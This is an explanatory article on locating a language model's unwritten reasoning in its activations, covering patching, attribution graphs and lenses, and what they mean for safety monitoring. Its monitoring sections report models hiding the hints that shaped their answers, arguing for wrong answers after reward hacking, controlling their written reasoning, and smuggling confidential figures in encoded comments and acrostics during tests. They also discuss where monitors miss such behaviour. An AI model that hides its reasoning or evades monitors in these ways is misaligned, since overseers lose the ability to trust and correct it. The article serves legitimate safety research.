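# Locating and recovering intermediate reasoning in language model activations for monitoring

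## What intermediate computation is, and why monitors look for it inside the model

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To make a prediction, it computes intermediate results that it may never write down, such as a partial sum, the fact that connects a question to its answer, or a judgement that the scenario in the prompt is a test. These results exist inside the network as patterns of numbers, and researchers have developed methods to locate them, put them into words and test whether the model uses them. Much of the interest comes from safety work. To catch a model misbehaving, developers rely heavily on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, but with some of the newest models that text is less informative.

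### A prompt with a missing step

A competent model continues the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "eight". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the obvious way to get the answer is to first identify the animal as a spider.

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. This prompt comes to about eleven tokens, one to a word, and each has its own token position, from "The" at position 1 to "webs" at 10 and "is" at 11. A transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, keeps a long list of numbers at every position and passes it up through a stack of layers. That running list is the residual stream. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the outcome back in. Leaving aside some rescaling, the update at layer ℓ and position t is

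h(ℓ+1, t) = h(ℓ, t) + A(ℓ, t) + M(ℓ, t)

where h is the residual stream, A is the output of attention and M is the output of a small feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions: it computes how relevant each earlier position is to position t and brings over a weighted mix of what those positions hold. The feed-forward network works on position t alone. An activation is the list as it stands at one layer and one position, so a model with 80 layers would hold 880 of them for this prompt.

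*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, explains that at the first layer, an activation holds hardly any information beyond which token stands at its position. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the residual stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In this example, the top-scoring tokens should be "eight" or "8". One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one new token, which the model appends to the text before it runs again.

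This structure narrows down where the model could represent "spider". Attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones, so the model can't use "webs" at "animal", and "webs" is the first position with enough information to identify the spider. If the model uses this intermediate step, it has to represent "spider" in an earlier layer than "eight", and attention has to carry either "spider" or its leg count to "is", where the model produces the answer. But the model may not represent "spider" at all, because it could have learned a direct association between "legs", "webs" and "eight" from its training text.

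A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can perform in one forward pass. The model can exceed this limit by writing out intermediate results. Once it has written "spider", for example, the next pass takes that word as input. Models therefore tend to write out long reasoning, but they can do short reasoning without writing it down.

### Four claims about one result

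Suppose someone reports that the model "thought of a spider". There are four different claims this could be, and people often run them together.

The weakest claim is that the spider is *decodable*, meaning that some outside method can recover it from an activation. One such method is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a chosen property. A probe might tell spider prompts from beetle prompts almost perfectly, but that is poor evidence that the model uses the spider to reach its answer. A probe could probably also recover from the same activation at "webs" that the word is plural or that it has four letters, and neither fact is relevant to counting legs.

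A result is *causally relevant* if changing it inside the model changes the output in the predicted way. For example, replacing spider with ant, and changing nothing else, should change "eight" to "six". A result can be causally relevant even if nobody can decode it. If an experimenter replaces the whole activation at "webs" with one from a run on a different prompt, the answer may change to the other prompt's answer. The experimenter then knows that something at that layer and position matters, but not how the model represents it.

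A result is *verbalizable* if the model holds it in a form it could put into words if asked. In the same study of Claude models, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply", and the model wrote out the count. At intermediate layers, their method, the Jacobian lens, picked up words that the model was disposed to produce at some point, including "halfway", "done" and "consciousness". That readout alone does not establish that the counting depended on "halfway". The method also covers only single tokens, so it can miss a name that takes several tokens, even if the model would give that name immediately when asked.

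Finally, the result may be *written* in the chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which documents the flagship model the company released in September 2026, gives an example of written text with no apparent role in producing the answer. The model was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and was told to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near the window, then gave the right answer. This description is unlikely to have helped Astra find the name, and the causally relevant computation appeared nowhere in the text.

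### Monitoring and explanation

Which of the four claims matters depends on whether the goal is monitoring or explanation. A monitor has to flag bad cases in a large volume of traffic, using little compute and making few errors. An investigator explaining one particular output has to establish what led to it, and can spend hours doing so.

Serious misbehaviour is rare, so even a monitor with a low false positive rate can raise mostly false alarms. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra in a simulation, and its monitor flagged 34 of them at severity 3, the level for behaviour that a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and would strongly object to. Suppose all 34 were real and there were no others. A monitor that caught all of them but also flagged 1% of the innocent tasks would raise about 540 false alarms, so about 94% of its alerts would be false.

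For monitoring, a decodable signal can be enough. If some pattern in the activations accompanies deception in nearly every known case, a monitor can use it whether or not the model itself uses it. But the association may break after further training, or on a type of task that the monitor's builders never sampled. A causally relevant signal should be more reliable, since the behaviour depends on it. Explaining the behaviour requires evidence of causal relevance, which a monitor's verdict does not provide. OpenAI noted this limit when it used a second model to search Astra's chains of thought for cases in which reasoning about grading or oversight had shaped the behaviour. It cautioned that this judgement is "necessarily not causal", because it rests on interpreting the text.

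### What the chain of thought leaves out

In April 2025 Anthropic published a test of whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers gave two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer in the prompt. Some hints were right and some deliberately wrong. Some were innocuous, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A, or invented metadata containing the answer. Others were meant to be worrying, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system, what the answer was, and that it could decide whether to use it. In one case Claude chose D without the hint and C with it, and its chain of thought never mentioned the metadata that had changed its answer.

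The researchers first compared the models' answers with and without the hints to check that the models used them, then counted how often the chain of thought mentioned the hints. Claude mentioned them 25% of the time on average and R1 39%. For the class of prompts that included the unauthorized-access message, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

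Anthropic then tried to raise these rates by training Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, where a model needs its written reasoning more. The rates rose at first, by a relative 63% on one evaluation and 41% on another, then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, two sets of exam-style questions. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in over half of the test environments they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. They often argued for the wrong answer instead.

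On one reading, this is less of a problem for monitoring than the percentages suggest. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, from the evaluation group METR, argues that a chain of thought is better understood as a scratchpad than as a narrative of how the model reached its answer. Models use it for work that needs memory or planning over many steps, and most safety analyses may not require it to record every influence. Taking a hint involves so little reasoning that a model can do it within a forward pass, without writing it down. Anthropic conceded that the tasks were not hard enough to require a chain of thought, and that on harder ones a model might be unable to avoid writing down its real reasoning.

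That seems right as far as it goes, and it moves the question to how much a model can do without writing.

### How much the newest models do without writing

OpenAI found that, with reasoning switched off, Astra completes a much larger set of tasks than earlier models did, including tasks that demand an immediate number and so leave no room to reason in the output. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the model's time horizon without a chain of thought (the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human) may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no current plans to offer this no-reasoning mode to customers, but if the ability carries over to ordinary use, a model could do more of a harmful task before anything incriminating appeared in its text.

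OpenAI also measured monitorability by having Astra perform a task and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answer a question about what Astra did, such as whether a planted hint influenced the answer or whether the code cheats its tests. The score combines the share of true cases that the monitor flags with the share of innocent cases that it clears, so a monitor cannot score well by flagging everything. OpenAI ran the evaluations with three views of the same behaviour and compared the results for Astra with those for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the monitored model.

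| What the monitor sees | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning; the gap narrows as the reasoning gets longer |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths of output |

Most of the loss in the first row comes from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought are shorter, more of them are empty or nearly empty, and they often omit or weaken the evidence that the monitor needs. In two of the test environments, the gap persists even when the chains of thought are long. There, the planted influence shifts Astra's answers while its written reasoning contains what looks like an independent rationale, as in the 2025 hint experiment. The better score on actions is partly accidental, because in one task both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, but Astra put them in conspicuous encoded comments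 while its predecessor used acrostics and image captions.

Models have also gained more control over their chains of thought. OpenAI had earlier reported that reasoning models struggled to follow instructions about their chains of thought, even when told of a monitor. It gave Astra the same kind of test, which adds an instruction about the form of the reasoning to an ordinary exam question, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain keywords. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI is still looking for the cause. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct training pressure on the content of the chain of thought, and it found that control rose along with what the model can do without writing out its reasoning.

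Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is among the most capable the company has tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as "weak evidence" that the model may be harder to monitor.

There are also substantial reasons to be less concerned. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task depends on inside text about something else. If a task needs written reasoning, that reasoning is visible, so the danger is largely limited to what the model can do without it. Most of the evidence of evasion also comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade. When it told Astra to sabotage a reconstruction of the company's own services and conceal the sabotage, a sensitive monitor with the full record of reasoning and actions caught almost all of it, although OpenAI's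 production system sometimes gave it too low a priority to page the security team. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 in internal use found no deliberate underperformance and no long-running deception. In its August 2026 risk report, the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card for the November successor, tentatively agreed that "low" still holds.

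These reassurances are weaker than they sound. A clean monitoring record is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would have caught the behavior it was looking for. Limiting the danger to tasks that need no written reasoning is reassuring only while those tasks are small, which the tenfold estimate puts in doubt. A model that writes out no reasoning still has to compute its answer, and it does so in its activations. OpenAI says it is investigating activation monitoring, among other alternatives, and has committed to accepting no further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate that a model's alignment holds up outside training.

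## Finding which layers and token positions matter by changing activations

An 80-layer model produces 880 activations, one per layer for each token, when it reads the eleven-token question about the animal that spins webs. If the model identifies a spider before answering "eight", some of those activations carry that intermediate result and most probably don't. The direct way to find out which ones matter is to change them one at a time and see whether the answer changes. The standard technique, activation patching, copies an activation from one run of the model into another.

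### One patch, then a grid of them

Patching needs two prompts. The clean prompt produces the behaviour under study, and the contrast prompt resembles it closely but leads to a different answer. The spider question pairs well with "The number of legs on the animal that makes honey is", which a competent model should complete with "six". The two prompts are equally long and differ only at positions 9 and 10, so every activation in one run has a counterpart in the other. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs:

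1. Clean run: run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Contrast run: run it on the contrast prompt and record the output.
3. Patched run: run it on the contrast prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the stored one. Everything downstream then computes from the altered activation.

The experimenter also needs a number that says how far the output leans towards one answer. Zhang and Nanda recommend the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, here m = score("eight") − score("six"). The normalized effect of the patch is

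E = (m_patched − m_contrast) / (m_clean − m_contrast)

An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. Values outside that range are possible, and a negative effect means the patch pushed the model further towards "six".

Suppose m is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the contrast run, and patching "webs" at layer 30 gives m = 3.2. The effect is (3.2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.90. Repeating this for other layers and positions fills in a grid. All the numbers in this grid are invented.

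| Layer | "animal" | "spins" / "makes" | "webs" / "honey" | "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

The column for "animal" has to be zero. The prompts are identical up to that point and later tokens can't affect earlier positions, so the patch replaces an activation with a copy of itself. The 0.98 in the bottom corner is also expected, since the model produces its answer from that position a few layers later. The informative change happens between layers 30 and 50, where the effect disappears at "webs" and appears at "is". Attention apparently moves the decisive information in those layers.

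The grid does not show what that information is. At layer 30, the activation at "webs" might hold the spider, the number eight or little more than the word itself. The property an experiment traces depends on how its prompts differ. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Copying in activations from an Italian translation would locate where the model stores the language of the prompt, while copying in activations from "The Louvre is in" would locate where it stores the landmark. To test for the spider, an experimenter could copy the "webs" activation into a question about the number of wings on the animal that makes honey. The answer should change from "four" to "zero" if the activation holds a spider, but not if it holds only a leg count.

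Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, ran a full sweep on GPT-2 small, an old model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. The sweep covered 12 layers and 15 positions for each of 30 prompt pairs, a total of 5,400 patched runs. The position of the correct name had a positive effect throughout the network, and by layers 10 and 11 the prediction was determined at the final position. Munigety then patched individual attention heads, the units that work in parallel inside each attention layer. One head in layer 9 had an effect of 1.02. Patching the heads took about seven minutes on an ordinary processor, but only because the model is tiny by current standards.

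### Activations the model would never produce

An earlier variant, usually called causal tracing, needs no second prompt. As *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes it, the experimenter adds random noise to the subject's tokens, such as "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer answers correctly, and then restores clean activations to see which ones bring the correct answer back. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) used this method to trace factual recall to the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Edits to the model's weights also worked best there, which seemed to confirm the location.

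The problem with adding noise to a phrase is that the result is unlike anything the model normally processes. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts, and compared adding noise with swapping the subject for a similar one. The effect of the feed-forward networks peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with swaps. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. In the task with the two names, noise also made one early attention head look harmful, although earlier work had shown that this head helps.

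Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the mechanisms it is meant to expose. They call their evidence tentative and don't claim that the noise results are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks swaps gave a sharper peak than noise. They still recommend swaps because a swapped prompt is an ordinary prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly object to the common practice of setting activations to zero, since zero is not a special value for the model. Replacing activations with their average over many prompts is slightly better.

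Matched prompts reduce this problem but don't remove it. A patched run still combines an activation about webs with a sentence about honey, and the model may never have processed that combination before.

### Restoring an activation and corrupting one

The patches so far have copied activations from the clean (spider) run into the contrast (honey) run. If restoring one activation brings back "eight", that activation was sufficient to change the answer, given everything else in the contrast run. An experimenter can also copy an activation from the honey run into the spider run. If the model then stops answering "eight", the original activation was necessary in that run. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

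They explain the difference with logic gates, and the spider question can illustrate both kinds. One possible contrast prompt changes both the body part and the animal: "The number of wings on the animal that makes honey is". The model needs both "legs" and the spider to reach "eight". Restoring only "legs" should give the number of legs on a honeybee, and restoring only the spider should give the number of wings on a spider. Neither patch brings back "eight", so an experimenter who only restores activations would miss both. Corrupting either one in the clean run destroys the answer, so an experimenter who corrupts activations would find both.

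Now suppose the clean prompt is redundant, as in "The number of legs on a spider, the animal that spins webs, is". Corrupting only "spider" or only "webs" may not change the answer, because the other is enough. In this case, restoring clean activations identifies both.

A successful restoration is also weaker evidence about the patched location than it seems. Restoring an activation in a late layer restores the results of all the earlier computation that fed into it, so the patch at layer 70 could score 0.98 even if nothing at layer 70 helps identify animals.

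In some models, components compensate for one another only when an experimenter interferes. In GPT-2 small's name task, certain heads copy the correct name to the output. When researchers disable one of them, a backup head that normally contributes little starts copying the name instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such compensation offset about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a component that normally adds 10 points to the right answer's score would lower the score by only 3. An experimenter who ranks components by the damage their removal does would still detect this one but rank it far too low.

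Munigety's experiments show how hard it can be to interpret a removal that has little effect. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation as a combination of a few directions, or features, from a large set. Some features responded strongly when one particular name was the answer. Removing one of them lowered the model's preference for that name by 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.73 for the correct name, so the feature had a causal role. But the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly with fifteen such features removed at once. Backup heads could be part of the reason. The fifteen features also accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activation, so the rest of the activation could still have carried the name. The most selective of these features tended to have the weakest causal effects, so a feature's selectivity for a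 concept is a poor guide to how much the model relies on it.

If removing one component doesn't change the answer, that is only weak evidence that the component was unused, because another may have compensated for it. The practical remedy is to patch in both directions and to remove suspected backups together.

### Patching one direction inside an activation

An activation can hold the animal, the grammar of the sentence and much else at once, so researchers often want to replace only the part that encodes one property. They assume that this part lies along some direction v, a vector of length 1, and replace only the amount of the activation that lies along it:

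a_patched = a_contrast + (v·a_clean − v·a_contrast) v

This is more precise than replacing the whole activation, but it can cause a worse error. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can create an effect that the model does not normally have. Their argument relies on two perpendicular directions. The activation's value along the first differs between the prompts, but later parts of the model don't use it. Changing the activation along the second would change the answer, but its value there is the same in both prompts, so the model doesn't normally use that direction to tell them apart.

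We can write an activation as a pair of numbers, one for each direction. Suppose the clean activation is (1, 0) and the contrast activation is (−1, 0). They differ only in the first number, which doesn't affect the model's answer. An experimenter then patches the clean activation's component along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, into the contrast activation. The clean activation has 1/√2 along v and the contrast activation has −1/√2, so the patch adds √2 times v, which is (1, 1), and the result is (0, 1). The second number is now 1, a value that neither prompt produced, and the answer changes as if the experimenter had found where the model stores the animal.

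This can easily happen when a computer searches for the direction that changes the output most, because the search favors this kind of combination. Makelov and colleagues found a case in the name task, where the search returned a direction inside a feed-forward network that seemed to encode the position of a name, although earlier work had found that this network contributes almost nothing to the task. They expect such directions in many feed-forward networks, because many directions in the hidden layer have no effect on what the network writes to the residual stream.

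Makelov and colleagues seem right to doubt the innocent explanation, that the network really does hold two signals about the name that normally cancel out. They find it implausible that so many networks would contain such pairs.

Patching the whole activation is a useful check. In the toy case, this changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), so the second number stays at 0 and the answer does not change. If patching a direction has a large effect but patching the full activation has none, the direction is suspect. The residual stream is less prone to the illusion, and Makelov and colleagues found a direction there for the same position information, which further experiments supported. This is somewhat reassuring about swaps along the Jacobian lens's word vectors, which also change selected directions in the residual stream.

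### Estimating patches with gradients, and following paths

A full grid for the spider question takes 880 patched runs for a single pair of prompts. Attribution patching replaces them with an estimate. The gradient of m with respect to an activation records how much m would change for a tiny change in each of its numbers. Multiplying this gradient by the difference between the two runs gives

m_patched − m_contrast ≈ (a_clean − a_contrast) · ∇m

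with the gradient taken in the contrast run. A single backward pass, the same calculation that developers use in training, yields the gradient for every layer and position. Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore replace 882 forward passes.

The estimate assumes the model is linear between the two activations. In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) bounds the error by half the largest curvature between them times the squared size of the change, so the estimate is accurate for small changes but may not be for large ones. For example, suppose m depends on a single number x through an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 10, and the patch moves x from −6 to 6. The true change in m is 9.95, but the estimate is only 0.3 because the curve is nearly flat at −6. Attention can behave like this, because a head that puts almost all its weight on one token barely reacts to a small change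 but may switch completely to another token after a full swap.

Adding up estimates from different layers causes a second error. If one component affects the output only through another, and a patch changes both by the same amount, each estimate includes the full effect and the sum counts it twice. Asiaee recommends using these estimates only to rank candidates, then patching the top candidates together and measuring their combined effect.

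Even an exact grid doesn't show how two components are connected. Suppose patching head A changes the answer, and so does patching a later head B. A may act only through B, or it may write to the output directly while B adjusts the strength of the signal. Path patching distinguishes these cases by letting the change in A reach one chosen component while everything else receives the original values. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with the whole residual stream, then patching smaller components, and finally patching paths. Each step multiplies the number of possible experiments, and the gradient estimate helps most when that number is large.

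### Attribution graphs

All these methods require the experimenter to choose in advance what to vary. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that instead starts from a single prompt and maps the steps behind the answer in an attribution graph.

They first train a stand-in for the model's feed-forward networks, which are difficult to interpret because each of their units takes part in many unrelated jobs. The stand-in consists of features that are mostly inactive, so that each one is more likely to correspond to a recognizable concept. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones:

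ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over layers k ≤ ℓ

Here a(k) lists the feature activations at layer k, the matrices W are learned, and ŷ(ℓ) approximates the output of the real feed-forward network at layer ℓ. Training rewards accurate approximation and penalizes activating many features at once. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest version had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

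To explain one answer, the researchers hold the model's attention patterns fixed and add an error term wherever the stand-in's approximation is off, so that it reproduces the original output exactly on that prompt. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The link from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activity of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection through the residual stream and the fixed attention. The full graph can have millions of links. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes while giving up about 20% of the behaviour explained, and the researchers then group similar features by hand.

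*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Like the spider question, the prompt leaves out a middle step. In the graph, features for Dallas fed features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" fed a group that pushes the model to name a capital. Together, the Texas features and this group raised the score of "Austin". The graph also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model appears to combine two-step reasoning with a memorized shortcut.

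The analysis so far describes the stand-in, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the real model by suppressing groups of features inside it. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features that promote naming a capital largely intact, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. They then ran the same analysis on a prompt about Oakland, took the California features from it, and substituted them for the Texas features in the Dallas prompt. The model answered "Sacramento".

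The swap is the strongest evidence of the three. Damaging a model can spoil its answer for many reasons, but the swap replaced one intermediate result and produced exactly the answer that follows from the replacement, which is hard to explain unless the model uses that step. This meets the standard of causal relevance for this prompt, but it doesn't show how much the model relies on the shortcut when its activations are left unchanged.

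### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even for those prompts, their published account covers only a small fraction of the mechanism.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average error in reconstructing feed-forward outputs, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| The same for a smaller 18-layer model | 11.5% |
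| Prompts on which the stand-in, without error terms, predicts the same next token as the 18-layer model | 50% |
| In one example graph, share of the inputs to important nodes that come from features and not from error terms | 80% |
| In the same graph, share of the influence on the answer that traces back to the prompt | 61% |

Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph also leaves out how the model chooses where to attend. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option. It didn't show how the model had worked out that B was correct, since that happened in the choice of where to attend. The graph can miss steps in which some features suppress others. For example, features for familiar names suppress Haiku's features for being unable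 to answer. To find the suppressed features, the researchers compared a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". This required a contrast prompt, which the method was meant to avoid.

The most worrying failure for safety work involved a request for password-stealing software, written in scrambled capitals and misspellings. The model refused, but the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal because nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error term. Unusual inputs like this are the ones a safety investigator would most like to understand. Lindsey and colleagues warn of a "very significant likelihood" that the method would miss the computation that matters for safety.

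The checks have limits too. The researchers usually intervened on whole groups of features, often pushed them to negative values that the model might never reach, and chose the layers where the effect was largest. In the problem 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as expected if the model had added 9 + 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would predict 92. In a more systematic comparison, Ameisen and colleagues found that the graph's predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. The stand-in and the real model responded similarly one layer after an intervention, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are best treated as a source of hypotheses, with far more trust placed in short links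 supported by an intervention than in long, untested chains.

The method has at least spread beyond a single lab. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for drawing these graphs for models with downloadable weights, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

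### How many runs a causal claim needs

A single successful patch may be a fluke of one prompt, and a sweep over hundreds of locations will turn up some large effects by chance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this by requiring researchers to specify the prompts, interventions and score that define their average, then computing a confidence bound for it. Unlike ordinary confidence intervals, these bounds stay valid even if researchers check the results repeatedly and stop as soon as they are convincing.

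Asiaee tested the method on GPT-2 small and the name task, restoring groups of attention heads that earlier work had identified. It took 102 patched runs to certify with 95% confidence that 13 heads restore at least 90% of the behaviour on average, and 357 runs to certify that they restore at least 95%. An older type of bound, which does not account for how little the scores vary, needed 1,875 runs for the first claim and could not establish the second within 2,000.

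Those numbers are practical for one claim chosen in advance, but searching a grid takes many more runs. With a simple fixed-sample bound, estimating an average effect to within 0.05 takes ln(2/δ) / (2 × 0.05²) prompt pairs, where δ is the accepted chance of error, or 738 pairs for δ = 5%. To keep the same overall chance of error across all 880 locations of the spider question, δ must be divided by 880. Each location then needs 2,094 pairs, and the whole grid needs about 1.8 million patched runs. In Asiaee's experiments, bounds that adapt to the variation in the scores reduced the computation needed by a factor of 10 to 30. Another sensible way to reduce computation is to search with a faster method and certify only the few locations it suggests, on fresh prompts.

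A certificate is also only as useful as the claim it certifies. On a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, Asiaee compared the original with simplified versions while swapping some of their internal values. One simplified version agreed with the original 99% of the time when each value had a one-in-ten chance of being swapped, and 69% of the time when the chance was one in two. Both figures are correct, but they measure agreement at different swap rates. Asiaee also cuts off the score for restored behaviour at 0 and 1, so a component that helps on some prompts and does equal harm on others would appear helpful.

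A certificate also does not identify the true mechanism. In the name task, 3 heads passed the 90% threshold almost as fast as 13 did. Asiaee states that the method controls estimation errors but cannot establish that the proposed explanation captures the right causal structure.

### Why this suits investigators better than monitors

A single patch takes two prompts and three forward passes. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, notes that researchers normally sweep across layers, positions and prompt pairs. A coding task with 10,000 tokens of text has 800,000 activations in an 80-layer model, so a full sweep would take 800,000 patched runs, each over the whole text. An investigator can limit the sweep to a few suspicious passages, including positions in a written chain of thought, but a monitor has to check every task as it arrives.

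The gradient estimate reduces the computation to three passes, but it still needs a contrast prompt, which live traffic doesn't include. To find where a model represents that a scenario is a test, someone would have to rewrite the scenario without the cues that make it look like a test, and keep the two versions aligned token by token. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that for open-ended behaviour such as following instructions, changing the instruction may change the task itself, and the score of a single next token is too narrow a measure of whether the model is following the instruction.

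Comparing two models on the same input avoids the need for a contrast prompt. In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee copied activations from fine-tuned versions of a 410-million-parameter model into the original. In two of three subject areas, copying the activations of five components recovered more than 90% of the gain in the likelihood of the reference answers. This could help a developer find where training changed a model's behaviour. The method requires a second model that differs in the right way. An investigator may have one, but it usually isn't available when monitoring live traffic.

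Analysis with attribution graphs can start without a contrast prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained analyst can sometimes identify the key mechanism in under ten minutes. That is quick for an investigation but far too slow for monitoring a million conversations a day.

These methods can still show a monitor's builders where to look. Once patching has located a signal, a probe can read that layer and position during the model's normal run with almost no extra computation. But the causal evidence applies to the prompts researchers used to collect it. When Munigety reworded the name task, the attention head in layer 9 still had an effect of 0.96. The name features were less robust. Their causal effects could weaken substantially when the prompts changed, even when the features still responded to the same names. A monitor built on such a feature would keep raising flags after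 the model had largely stopped relying on it, and the monitor's readings would not show the change.

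## Reading single words from intermediate layers

Patching shows that the activation at "webs" affects the answer to the spider question, but not what the activation contains. A probe can check it for "spider" only if someone thought to train a probe for that concept. Vocabulary lenses turn an activation into a ranked list of tokens from the model's vocabulary, so nobody has to guess the concept in advance. If the lens works, "spider" should appear near the top of the list.

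### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest of these methods, the logit lens, comes from a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist. It applies the model's own last step, a rescaling followed by the unembedding matrix W_U, to an activation h from an earlier layer, as if the network ended there:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm is the rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens works near the end of the network because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so with a few layers left, most of the unembedding's input is already in place. In earlier layers, the model may represent "spider" along a different direction, which later layers convert into the one the unembedding uses for that word. The logit lens then compares the activation with the wrong directions and returns mostly fragments.

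Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, called the logit lens "often brittle". As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarizes their findings, it favours some tokens over others, is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on BLOOM and OPT, two older families of open models. Their tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer ℓ:

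tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ))

Training adjusts the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ so that the readout matches the model's final output as closely as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens was more predictive and more reliable than the logit lens. It is useful for studying how early a model's prediction forms. Its objective is poorly suited to finding unstated steps, because it trains the lens to return "eight" even at a layer where the model has only computed "spider".

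### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the trained correction with a measured one. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is the method behind the counting example in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It starts from the effect of a very small change. Nudging one number in the activation at layer ℓ and position t shifts the final residual stream at that position and at every later one. The Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, records how far each number in the final stream moves per unit of nudge. The J-lens uses its average:

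J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, this reduces to the logit lens.

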